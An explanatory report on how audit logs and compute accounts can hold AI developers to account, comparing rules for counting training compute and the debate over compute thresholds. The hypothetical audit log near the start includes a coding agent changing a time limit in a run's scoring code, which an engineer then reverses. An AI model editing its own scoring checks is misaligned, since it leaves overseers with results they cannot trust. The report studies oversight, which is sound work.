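# Audit logs and compute accounting as ways to hold AI developers to account

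## What are audit logs and compute accounts, and when does a record make anyone accountable?

Audit logs and compute accounts are records that a company developing artificial intelligence (AI) keeps of its own work. An audit log is a time-ordered record of events and decisions, detailed enough for someone else to reconstruct what happened. A compute account lists how much computation the company used for each activity. Regulators, auditors and researchers want these records because they cannot watch the work itself. They usually also want safety metrics, which are numbers meant to track how dangerous a model is or how well its developer controls it.

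Compute, in this field, is an amount of calculation and not the hardware that performs it. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. (FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations a chip performs each second.) Suppose a company called Larkfield has trained and released a language model. Its compute account for the year might look like this:

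| Activity | Compute (10²⁵ FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the released model | 4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.0 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 0.5 |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | 5.5 |
| Evaluation | 0.1 |
| Use of models by Larkfield's own staff and agents | 0.9 |
| Use of models by customers | 8.0 |
| Total | 20.0 |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a proposal for tracking how far AI systems take over AI research, has a similar list of activities. It rates the feasibility of such an account as moderate to high, since the leading companies probably already track compute closely to control costs and plan their hardware. Sorting the uses into categories is harder, and it affects the total. A model's training compute is the total FLOP that a stated rule attributes to making it. If the rule covers only pretraining and reinforcement learning, Larkfield's figure is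 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP; if it also covers synthetic data, experiments and abandoned runs, the figure is 11 × 10²⁵. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) describes the same problem as unsettled for carbon, since the final training run is only one component of development, alongside smaller-scale trials, searches for good settings and runs that never lead to a product. Compute accounting is the practice of measuring, attributing and reporting compute use item by item.

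A few lines from Larkfield's audit log might read:

| Time | Who or what | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 09:12 | Head of research | Approved the start of reinforcement learning |
| 3 March, 09:40 | Training software | Started run 118 from checkpoint 61 |
| 19 March, 02:05 | Coding agent 7 | Changed a time limit in the run's scoring code |
| 19 March, 14:30 | Engineer on duty | Reversed the change |
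| 2 April, 16:55 | Safety lead | Waived the second round of cyber tests before release |

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment of training. An agent is a program that uses a model to work through a task on its own, and behind the entry for 02:05 there may be an agent transcript, the full record of that agent's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. Ordinary engineering tools tend to lack entries like the waiver. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* ("audit trail" is another name for an audit log), Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out that experiment-tracking software records settings, data versions and scores in fine detail but often omits who approved a change and why. Their design therefore records human decisions in the same sequence as machine events. Each approval, waiver or formal statement of compliance gets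 an entry with an owner, a reason, a scope, any conditions and a pointer to the supporting documents. They also want the log to be tamper-evident, so that a reader can detect a later change or deletion.

A safety metric, by comparison, is a single number. Larkfield might report that its new model completed 14 of 100 practice break-ins on simulated computer networks, up from 6 for the previous model. This number is a proxy for the damage that criminals could do with the model, which people care about but nobody can measure directly.

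### How a model is made, and what each stage leaves behind

A language model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that get their first useful values in pretraining. During this stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each batch of errors. Pretraining leaves a large, well-defined entry in the compute account because it needs months of planning and reserved hardware. Ojewale and colleagues ask that the log record the source, licence and filtering of each part of the text, the configuration of the run, and the approval to start it.

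In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both the attempts and the adjustments use compute. If the scores are based on human judgements, the log should show how the developer collected those judgements and which later training runs used them.

Evaluation uses little of the compute in Larkfield's account, but it produces most of the safety metrics. A score of 14 out of 100 means little unless the log records which checkpoint and which version of the test produced it, since the company may keep training and release a different checkpoint. Ojewale and colleagues would also have the log record the limitations the company knew about when it signed off the results.

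A company's own staff and agents may use a model before its release, or even if it is never released, often to write code or run experiments for the next one. Ojewale and colleagues' framework covers the stages from pretraining through adaptation and deployment to monitoring, but does not include this internal use. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* lists it separately as internal inference (inference means running a trained model). If compute for internal inference grows faster than compute for serving customers, the company may be handing more of its research to AI systems, but if both grow together, the business may simply be expanding. The compute account shows only how much compute was used, so an investigator needs the transcripts to see what the agents did with it.

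The log then records the name of whoever decided to release the system, the exact version and settings that went live, and who has the authority to withdraw that version. After release, it records complaints and incidents, along with who looked into each one and what they decided.

### From a record to accountability

A company can keep all of these records without being accountable to anyone. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Transparency alone does not meet this definition, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise it. Bovens also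 argued that consequences must be possible, though they need not be imposed, because otherwise the actor is merely providing information.

Writers on AI have adopted the definition with small changes. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, asks whether a forum can request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, makes explicit the standards the forum judges by and says the accountability relationship fails if any element is missing.

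Holding a developer to account through its records requires four things: a record exists, someone independent can check it, that person may demand an explanation, and a consequence can follow. Bovens does not require independence, and his forum can be the actor's own superior. The requirement is added here because the developer writes the record about itself. Independence is also a matter of degree. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes a scale of assurance levels for outside assessments of AI companies and an appendix on the risks of letting the audited company pay its auditor.

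To return to the last line of Larkfield's log, suppose the company had publicly promised to run two rounds of cyber tests before any release, but released the model after one. Some months later, it emerges that a hacker used the model.

If the safety lead had agreed to the waiver in a corridor, there would be no record. Nobody could establish whether the company skipped the second round, forgot it, or ran it and lost the results. Ojewale and colleagues describe the everyday version of this problem, where the facts exist but are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

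If the entry exists but only Larkfield's employees can read it, outsiders have no way to check the company's announcement that it followed its testing process.

An outside auditor who can read the log but has no right to question anyone would find the waiver and know that the second round never took place. She could not tell whether the safety lead had a good reason for the waiver, such as the second round repeating the first, or gave in to pressure to meet a launch date. More logging would not necessarily help. Ojewale and colleagues concede that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not their causes, and that investigators still have to interview staff.

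Finally, suppose the auditor is allowed to ask, and learns that it was the launch date. If no regulator, board or customer can act on her report, Larkfield can do the same with its next model. The auditor doesn't need the power to punish. Bovens observed that ombudsmen and audit offices usually cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliaments to pursue them.

The main benefit of an intact chain might come earlier, on 2 April, when the safety lead knows that somebody will ask about the waiver. Bovens counted prevention among the purposes of accountability, but this effect remains unproven for AI developers. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that future field experiments examine whether the availability of an audit changes how people behave.

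Coding agent 7 appears in the same column of the log as the engineer, but it cannot take the engineer's place before a forum. Kun complains that people can neither question nor sanction much of today's AI. A log entry under an agent's name therefore helps hold someone accountable only if it leads to a person or company that has to answer for the agent.

### The proposal of 2020

The idea of using both kinds of record on AI developers goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Many companies were then publishing ethical principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept to them, and critics spoke of "ethics washing". The report proposed that developers make verifiable claims, meaning statements specific enough for evidence to support or refute. It notes that airline passengers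 trust the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

Two of the report's ten recommendations concern these records. In one, Brundage and colleagues asked standards bodies to work with academia and industry on audit trail requirements for safety-critical uses of AI. They drew on the examples of the flight recorder and the functional safety standards of industries such as nuclear power. They thought that much of the material, such as code changes, logs of training runs and a model's outputs, could already be collected, but that there was no agreement on what to keep. A trail could start as early as the decision about what problem a system should solve.

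The other, more tentative recommendation was that one or more AI laboratories estimate the compute behind a single project in great detail and report whether others could do the same. Published figures were hard to compare because projects mixed different kinds of chip and levels of numerical precision, and built on previously trained models. Better figures would help researchers compare results. An auditor could also use them to notice that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project, and ask how the rest was used.

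That idea has since become a method, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls "compute accounting". A verifier estimates the total compute that a developer used and checks that the declared uses add up to nearly all of it. Suppose Larkfield's chips performed 25 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the year. The account above covers 80 per cent of that. The missing 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP equals the compute used for the released model's pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Larkfield could have trained a second model of the same size without declaring it. Even a perfect match would rule out undeclared use only at the data centres that the verifier knows about.

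Brundage and colleagues declined to call for uniformly comprehensive compute reporting, which has costs and might not work outside simple projects, and they thought it unclear who should see the reports. They also gave three reasons why checkable claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. Narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, so it is easier to establish a system's score on a safety test than to establish that the system is safe. People may not check a claim even when they could. And even when a check shows that a claim is false, the people harmed by the claim may lack the power to get anything corrected, which is why Brundage and colleagues also wanted regulation.

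### The missing standard

An auditor can compare Larkfield's account with a competitor's only if both companies counted compute in the same way. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University argued that no generally accepted standard for compute accounting existed. Large companies had built their own tracking systems and cloud providers offered tools to their customers, but the results did not match across the industry, or sometimes even between divisions of one company. CSET wanted a standard mainly so that companies could manage their compute budgets by established practice and governments could oversee AI more responsibly. Larger models sometimes show abilities that smaller ones lack, so a company or regulator could use a consistent count to decide when to require extra tests. CSET wanted standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards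 and Technology, to start from what the large companies already did internally.

Progress since then has been slow. The February 2025 version of *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* identifies only one openly available set of guidelines, from the Frontier Model Forum, a body of major technology companies that the paper describes as representing industry interests. CSET had also hoped that a standard would help measure environmental effects, but *Hugging Carbon* (2026) finds few standardised frameworks for the AI sector and hardly any disclosure.

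CSET's preferred comparison was with financial accounting. A firm can use several banks and still consolidate everything into one set of books under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles, the American rules for financial statements, so lenders and investors can compare it with other firms. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to bookkeeping, and to William I's demand in 1085 that the property holders of England render a count of what they possessed. Like a financial account, a compute account has items and a total, and it can be audited. But FLOP are less uniform than dollars, because an operation on 8-bit numbers and one on 64-bit numbers each count as one FLOP even though they make different demands on a chip. Risk has no agreed unit at all. Nobody knows how to add Larkfield's 14 practice break-ins to another company's score on questions about pathogens, or how to compare either with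 a quantity of FLOP. A financial auditor also has settled rules to check the books against, while Larkfield's auditor would first have to ask which rules the company had chosen.

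## How is the compute behind a model counted?

Developers usually calculate training compute instead of measuring it. One method uses the size of the model and the amount of training text, and the other uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast. Llama 3.1 405B, an older language model that Meta released in July 2024, is a good test of both methods because Meta published the figures they need.

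### Counting from the architecture

A model's weights are also called parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. To process one token, the software multiplies each parameter by an input number and adds the product to a running sum. If a parameter is 0.5 and its input is 3, the software adds 1.5 to the sum. Each parameter therefore takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The forward pass is the process of running the token through every layer this way to produce a prediction.

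In training, a backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first to find how each parameter should change. Suppose it reaches the same parameter with an error signal of 0.2, meaning that a small rise in the sum would raise the final error by 0.2 times as much. The software multiplies the signal by the input (0.2 × 3 = 0.6) to find how the error depends on the parameter, and adds the result to those from the other tokens in the batch. It also multiplies the signal by the parameter (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1) and adds the result to the signal for the layer before. Each of these two steps takes 2 FLOP, so the backward pass takes 4 FLOP per parameter and both passes together take 6. Changing the parameters takes a few more operations, but the software does that only once per batch, and Meta's batches grew to 16 million tokens.

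Over a whole training run, this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The same formula appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should estimate compute under the European Union's AI Act. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reports the same figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

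Here, "training tokens" means tokens processed, so a text used twice in training counts twice. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model is trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, which counts as about 10 trillion training tokens.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to others in the text. Attention multiplies intermediate results by one another rather than by parameters, and the compute it needs per token grows with the length of the text. The Commission treats this compute as negligible for ordinary large models, but it is not quite negligible for Llama. NVIDIA, which makes the chips Meta used, puts the compute for one sequence of 8,192 tokens at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, 9 per cent more than the formula's 1.99 × 10¹⁶. Attention probably explains most of the difference. Because longer texts need even more compute per token, Meta trained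 on them only in a final stage of about 800 billion tokens.

A bigger error is possible with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. A dense model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, uses every parameter for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for any one token, and 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters and 5.4 × 10²⁵ with all of them, fifteen times as much. The active parameters are the right ones to count because the rest are not used for that token. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) made this point in a footnote. The final guidelines define the formula with the total number of parameters but offer it only for dense models.

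### Counting from the hardware

The second method ignores the model's design:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and developers often multiply the first two terms and report the result in GPU-hours. Peak speed is the manufacturer's stated maximum. For the H100, the GPU that Meta used, NVIDIA gives 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches that speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Utilisation is the share of the peak that they achieve. Meta reported 400 trillion FLOP/s per GPU with 16,384 GPUs, which it gave as a utilisation of 41 per cent. Utilisation was 43 per cent with half as many GPUs, and 38 per cent in training on the longest texts.

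Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a fact sheet that accompanies the model, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours, or 1.11 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds, for the 405B version. The chips would have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP at peak speed, but they ran at 41 per cent of that speed and performed 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

This is 19 per cent more than the architectural figure. Part of the difference is lost time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training, 419 of them unexpected and most of those due to faulty hardware, though more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time still went to useful training. The 41 per cent is a speed during training, whereas GPU-hours normally include the time that chips spend waiting for a restart. Subtracting a tenth for lost time lowers the hardware figure to about 4.05 × 10²⁵, and adding NVIDIA's extra 9 per cent for attention raises the architectural figure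 to about 4.1 × 10²⁵. The close match is partly luck, since Meta gives only an upper limit for the lost time and attention adds more than 9 per cent on long texts, but the two corrections are large enough to account for the gap.

An outsider who doesn't know the utilisation has to guess it. The Commission assumed 50 per cent for two models it does not name. The same assumption would put Llama 3.1 405B at 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 45 per cent above the architectural figure. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) instead uses Meta's published range of 38 to 43 per cent to estimate GPU-hours for other training jobs, which is reasonable only if those jobs run about as efficiently as Meta's did.

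Even a published utilisation figure can mislead if readers don't know which maximum speed it is based on. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training text, reports an average of 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. This is 56 per cent of NVIDIA's peak, but 70 per cent of the 794.5 trillion FLOP/s that engineers consider achievable in practice. Multiplying NVIDIA's peak by 70 per cent would overstate the compute by about a quarter. The peak also depends on the number format. For 8-bit numbers, the H100's peak is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, twice the peak used above, so the calculation has to use the peak for the format the chips used.

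A further ambiguity comes from recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all can fill a chip's memory, so many developers discard some and recalculate them when needed. Repeating the whole forward pass would add 2 FLOP per parameter and token, raising the total from 6 to 8. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes a formula for training time that uses 8 instead of 6, probably for this reason.

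Engineers distinguish hardware utilisation, which includes repeated work, from model utilisation, which includes only the operations that the model's design requires. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a tool for modelling AI infrastructure, gives both for PaLM, a Google language model from 2022. Hardware utilisation was 57.8 per cent and model utilisation 46.2 per cent, so a count based on the hardware figure is 25 per cent higher. The tool's documentation attributes the gap to recomputation and to the exchange of results between two groups of chips. Recomputation explains little of Llama's gap, because Meta avoided it for texts of 8,192 tokens. For PaLM, the count depends on whether repeated work is treated as training compute.

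### Three sets of rules

The best-known attempts to settle such questions come from an industry body, a regulator and a group of researchers. The Frontier Model Forum published its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute in 2024. The Commission's guidelines followed in July 2025, with an annex on estimating compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier, also appeared in 2025 and proposes seven principles. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, and Casper and Bailey hold fellowships that it funds.

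They disagree partly because they want the total for different purposes. The Forum treats compute as a stand-in for a model's capability, so it counts the operations that went into the finished model. The Commission is also interested in capability, but takes a broader view of which compute contributes to it. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and its annex lists exceptions. Casper and colleagues start from the compute the developer used, because they expect companies to exploit any narrower definition.

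| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Leave out | Leave out | Count |
| Discarded branches | Leave out | Leave out if they only taught people something | Count |
| Making synthetic data | No rule | Count unless the data are public | Count |
| Training a teacher model | No explicit rule | Leave out | Count |
| Open resources | No rule | Count existing weights, leave out public synthetic data | Leave out, with one exception |
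| Safety-only work | No exemption | Count tuning, leave out testing | Leave out if justified |
| Numerical precision | All operations equal | All operations equal | No rule |
| Tolerance | 5 per cent for approximations | 30 per cent overall | Reasonable estimates, no figure |

The Forum argues that recomputation should be left out of the count because it replaces information that the chips could otherwise have kept in memory and adds nothing to the model's capability. That seems right if the count is meant to reflect capability. Otherwise, two developers who trained identical models would report different totals if one had chips with more memory. Casper and colleagues want recomputation counted because they think such exclusions let developers hide large parts of their work. They would even count multiplications by zero, which some training techniques produce in large numbers, since the hardware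 performs them. Their fear of gaming is less convincing here than elsewhere, because a developer cannot improve a model by repeating a calculation. But a verifier who compares declared compute with what the chips could have performed needs the repeated work counted, or it will look like undeclared use.

Discarded branches are versions of a model that the developer trained for a while and then dropped. The Forum leaves them out because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. The Commission similarly excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research. Casper and colleagues reply that a developer needs this work to arrive at the final model. They concede that basic research is a grey area, since a company may use one finding in many later models.

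The Commission's rule on synthetic data, which is training material written by a model, is in some tension with its treatment of experiments. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the developer had to make them all to select the 10. It does not count the compute for an experiment in making synthetic data that fails entirely. A developer who trains five branches and releases the best is selecting among whole models in much the same way. Whether the other four branches count depends on whether choosing the best is merely a lesson learnt by humans, and the annex does not discuss this case.

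### Teacher models, open models and safety work

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. The student can become much more capable than its own training compute would suggest, so Casper and colleagues consider distillation the most important loophole. They credit the Commission with counting teacher models, but they were working from its draft. Under the final annex, providers need not count a teacher's training compute, and the annex gives no reason for this. One argument for excluding it is that a single teacher may serve dozens of students, and counting its full compute toward each would put some very small models above the threshold. The argument against is that the Commission's own test is whether compute contributed to a model's capabilities, and the teacher's training plainly contributed to the student's.

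Under the Commission's rules, a student model's total includes part of the teacher's compute if the teacher generates training data that stay private. That part tends to be small. Generating text takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a teacher with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to generate a trillion tokens. Training the same teacher on 6.7 trillion tokens takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times as much.

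The Forum defines a model as something trained at least partly as a whole, from end to end. Under that definition, a teacher model that the developer trained separately would normally be another model with its own total, although no Forum rule mentions teachers. If a developer joins several independently trained models and then trains the combination, the Forum counts all the compute behind them. A chat model and a separate safety filter that run together but aren't trained together remain two models.

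Open resources are models and datasets that anyone can obtain for free. Casper and colleagues would exempt them from the count, partly because nobody can reliably establish how much compute went into them, and partly because everyone already has access to the capabilities they provide. If the exemption had no limits, a developer could publish a half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count anything the developer released in, say, the six months before the project began. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot split a project to divide the count.

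The Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. It does count the compute behind existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, even if the weights were free. A model built from Llama 3.1 405B therefore starts at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while under the researchers' principles it would start at zero unless Meta had made the new model. The Commission has separate thresholds for deciding when a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties.

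Casper and colleagues favor counting everything, but they would let developers leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for threats to national security. Otherwise, a developer just below a threshold would have a reason to skip such work. They acknowledge that companies may present ordinary product improvements as safety work, so they want developers to justify these exclusions in writing for an auditor to examine. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) because these diagnose a model without improving it. It does count safety tuning, because it counts all compute that directly changes the model's parameters.

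There is less disagreement about numerical precision. The Forum and the Commission both count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. The Forum argues that capability depends more on the number of operations than on their precision. Under this rule, an H100 can add up to twice as many FLOP per second to a developer's total when it runs 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic.

The two tolerances in the last row of the table apply to different things. The Forum would accept simplifications, such as ignoring some minor components of a model, as long as together they change the total by less than 5 per cent. The Commission asks for an estimate that the provider believes to be within 30 per cent of the true figure, whatever the source of error. It allows this much error because providers may have to estimate before training ends.

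### One ledger, two answers

Suppose Larkfield now builds a smaller model. It trains a teacher model for the purpose, tries several branches, recomputes some results to save memory and finishes with a little tuning that only makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The table below gives the compute in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (10.0 in the table) carries systemic risk, and gives its provider extra duties.

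| Item | Compute used | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Discarded branches | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Teacher model | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Safety-only tuning | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | 16.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 16.5 |

Only the researchers' rules put the model above the threshold, with a total roughly twice that under either of the other two sets of rules. The Forum's column assumes that the teacher is a separate model and that safety tuning counts like any other training. The Commission's column assumes that Larkfield's staff learned from the discarded branches but used nothing else from them.

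The teacher and the discarded branches account for most of the difference. Without recomputation, the total under the researchers' rules would still be 15.0, but without both the teacher and the branches it would be 9.5. The teacher alone could change the outcome under the Commission's rules. If the final guidelines had counted it, Larkfield would have reported 12.1. The sides disagree in principle about the safety exemption, but it changes the total by less than 1 per cent, so it would matter only for a model very close to the threshold.

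Larkfield's figure of 8.1 is also uncertain. The Commission's margin of 30 per cent amounts to about 2.4, so the true figure could be as high as 10.5 even if the estimate was honest. A company this close to the threshold can choose the rougher method in good faith and stay below it, when a more careful count might have put it above.

### The six-million-dollar model

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, drew worldwide attention because of reports that it had cost only about $6 million to train. Casper and colleagues use it as their example of distillation. They point out that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, and that the $6 million leaves out the compute used to train R1, which made the project look far cheaper than it was.

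The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report calculates a training cost of $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. DeepSeek states that this figure covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and experiments. The report also describes using a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning after pretraining. DeepSeek therefore disclosed the omission from the start, and the misleading comparison arose when others quoted the figure as the cost of the whole project.

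However, DeepSeek built R1, the teacher, on the pretrained version of V3, the student. Most of R1's cumulative compute is therefore V3's own pretraining, which the $5.576 million already includes, so adding R1's full total would count it twice. Of R1's compute, the $5.576 million leaves out only the further training that turned the pretrained model into R1, and Casper and colleagues do not estimate how much that was. This overlap is hard to show in an account that gives only one total per model. Listing activities instead allows each to be counted once.

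### What an itemised report would contain

Casper and colleagues would require developers to list every distinct activity in data preparation, pretraining, fine-tuning and testing, with six pieces of information for each. Larkfield's entry for its teacher model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Activity and purpose | Trained a model with 100 billion parameters to write examples for the smaller model |
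| Use of open resources | Public web text, no existing weights |
| Done solely to reduce risk? | No |
| Estimates | Token count rounded to the nearest 0.1 trillion, attention ignored |
| Calculation | 6 × 100 billion × 6.7 trillion FLOP; 2.8 million GPU-hours at $3 |
| Compute and cost | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP; $8.4 million |

A developer that claims an exemption or relies on an estimate would have to explain why and, if necessary, provide evidence. The entry for safety tuning would need the most explanation, because Larkfield would have to show that the tuning did not also make the model more useful.

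The report includes money because Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could trigger a duty. A developer can shift spending between the two. Paying people to write examples takes no compute but is more expensive than generating them with a model, which takes a lot of compute. Cost also helps when the developer buys answers from another company's model, because it will have an invoice even though it may not know how much compute went into them.

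A regulator with such a report could apply any of the three sets of rules to Larkfield's model and get 8.1 or 16.5 from the same entries. It could also recalculate old totals when the rules change, which Casper and colleagues think should happen as often as every three or six months. They warn that such reports would burden developers and that sensitive details could leak once a regulator has them. A list of every experiment and its size, for example, would interest a competitor.

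The Commission's annex is less demanding. Providers should document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty of the result, but they need not list the compute they left out. A reader of Larkfield's estimate would therefore see the 8.1 but could not work back to the 16.5.

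## What does a compute total say about a model, and would another measure say more?

A regulator who learns that Larkfield's model took 8.1 or 16.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train knows how much arithmetic went into it, but wants to know how much harm it could do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) connect compute to harm in three steps. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is its average error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, such as writing working code. More capability tends to bring more risk, because criminals can do more with the model and everyone else relies on it more. None of these connections is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

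Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, from the planned size of the model and the amount of text, but nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A cloud provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. A developer who stays under a threshold by using less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without losing its abilities. More compute also costs more money. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms.

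Heim and Koessler therefore want a compute threshold to act only as a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. They compare this with ecological assessments by the US Environmental Protection Agency, in which the agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and studies the risk closely only if it does. They think rules on copyright or on discrimination in hiring should not depend on compute at all.

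### Small models that beat large ones

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the language-model company Cohere, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Much of her evidence concerns small models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

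These comparisons are less damaging than they look, because parameters are only one part of compute. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B's developer used 3.5 trillion. At six FLOP per parameter per token, Llama took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10²⁴, so Falcon had more than twenty times the parameters but only about five times the compute. The weaker model still used more compute, which supports Hooker's point that a larger total does not guarantee a better model. But both models were well below 10²⁵ FLOP, the lower of the two general thresholds she discusses, and a threshold only needs to sort models correctly near the line. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, acknowledges that small models sometimes outperform larger ones but argues that the most advanced language models have consistently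 been those trained with the most compute.

Hooker also objects that no government has justified its choice of compute threshold. Doing so would require predicting which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers have a poor record of such predictions. Her clearest example is the separate threshold of 10²³ operations that a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set for models trained mainly on biological sequences. xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, yet Hooker sees no clear sign that it is more dangerous than earlier models. Heim and Koessler also doubt this threshold, because few studies have established scaling laws for biological models.

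Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adapts Hooker's essay as advice for policymakers. It contrasts compute thresholds with those doctors use for low birth weight and aviation authorities use for obstacles near airports, where good evidence links the measure to the harm. The primer takes most of its evidence from Hooker, and Cohere had an interest in the outcome, so it is not independent support for her argument. Two of the small models it cites as beating larger ones, Command R and Aya 23, are Cohere's own.

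In a direct reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept several of her points about compute but say that she misjudges what a threshold is for. Their reply works well against one of her examples, in which two models have the same training compute but only one has had safety training. Both would cross the threshold, and the tests that follow would distinguish them. The reply is weaker when a dangerous model stays below the threshold, because then nothing prompts anyone to test it. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and leave them partly to other rules. The dispute therefore depends largely on how often a dangerous model turns up below the threshold.

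### More thinking, same total

By 2025, even within OpenAI, the best model was no longer the one trained with the most compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, found that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. It is hard to say whether this was an exception, because the developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published their training totals and there appear to be no reliable outside estimates.

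A model with a smaller training total can outperform one with a larger total if it uses more run-time compute, the compute spent while answering. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before answering, and each token of those steps takes another forward pass. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP, while an answer with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much. The second answer may be far better, but the model's training total is the same either way. Users can also improve answers without changing that total by having the model attempt a problem many times and keeping the best attempt, or by giving it documents to consult.

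Hooker cites research that puts the benefit of techniques like these, along with extra training after pretraining, at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute, as do Heim and Koessler. Hooker concludes that thresholds ignore much of what makes a model dangerous. Heim and Koessler instead suggest that regulators leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements, and they doubt that a model could catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute. GPT-5 does not settle this, because it shows only that a model can outperform one trained on more compute, not whether it could do so with a hundredth as much.

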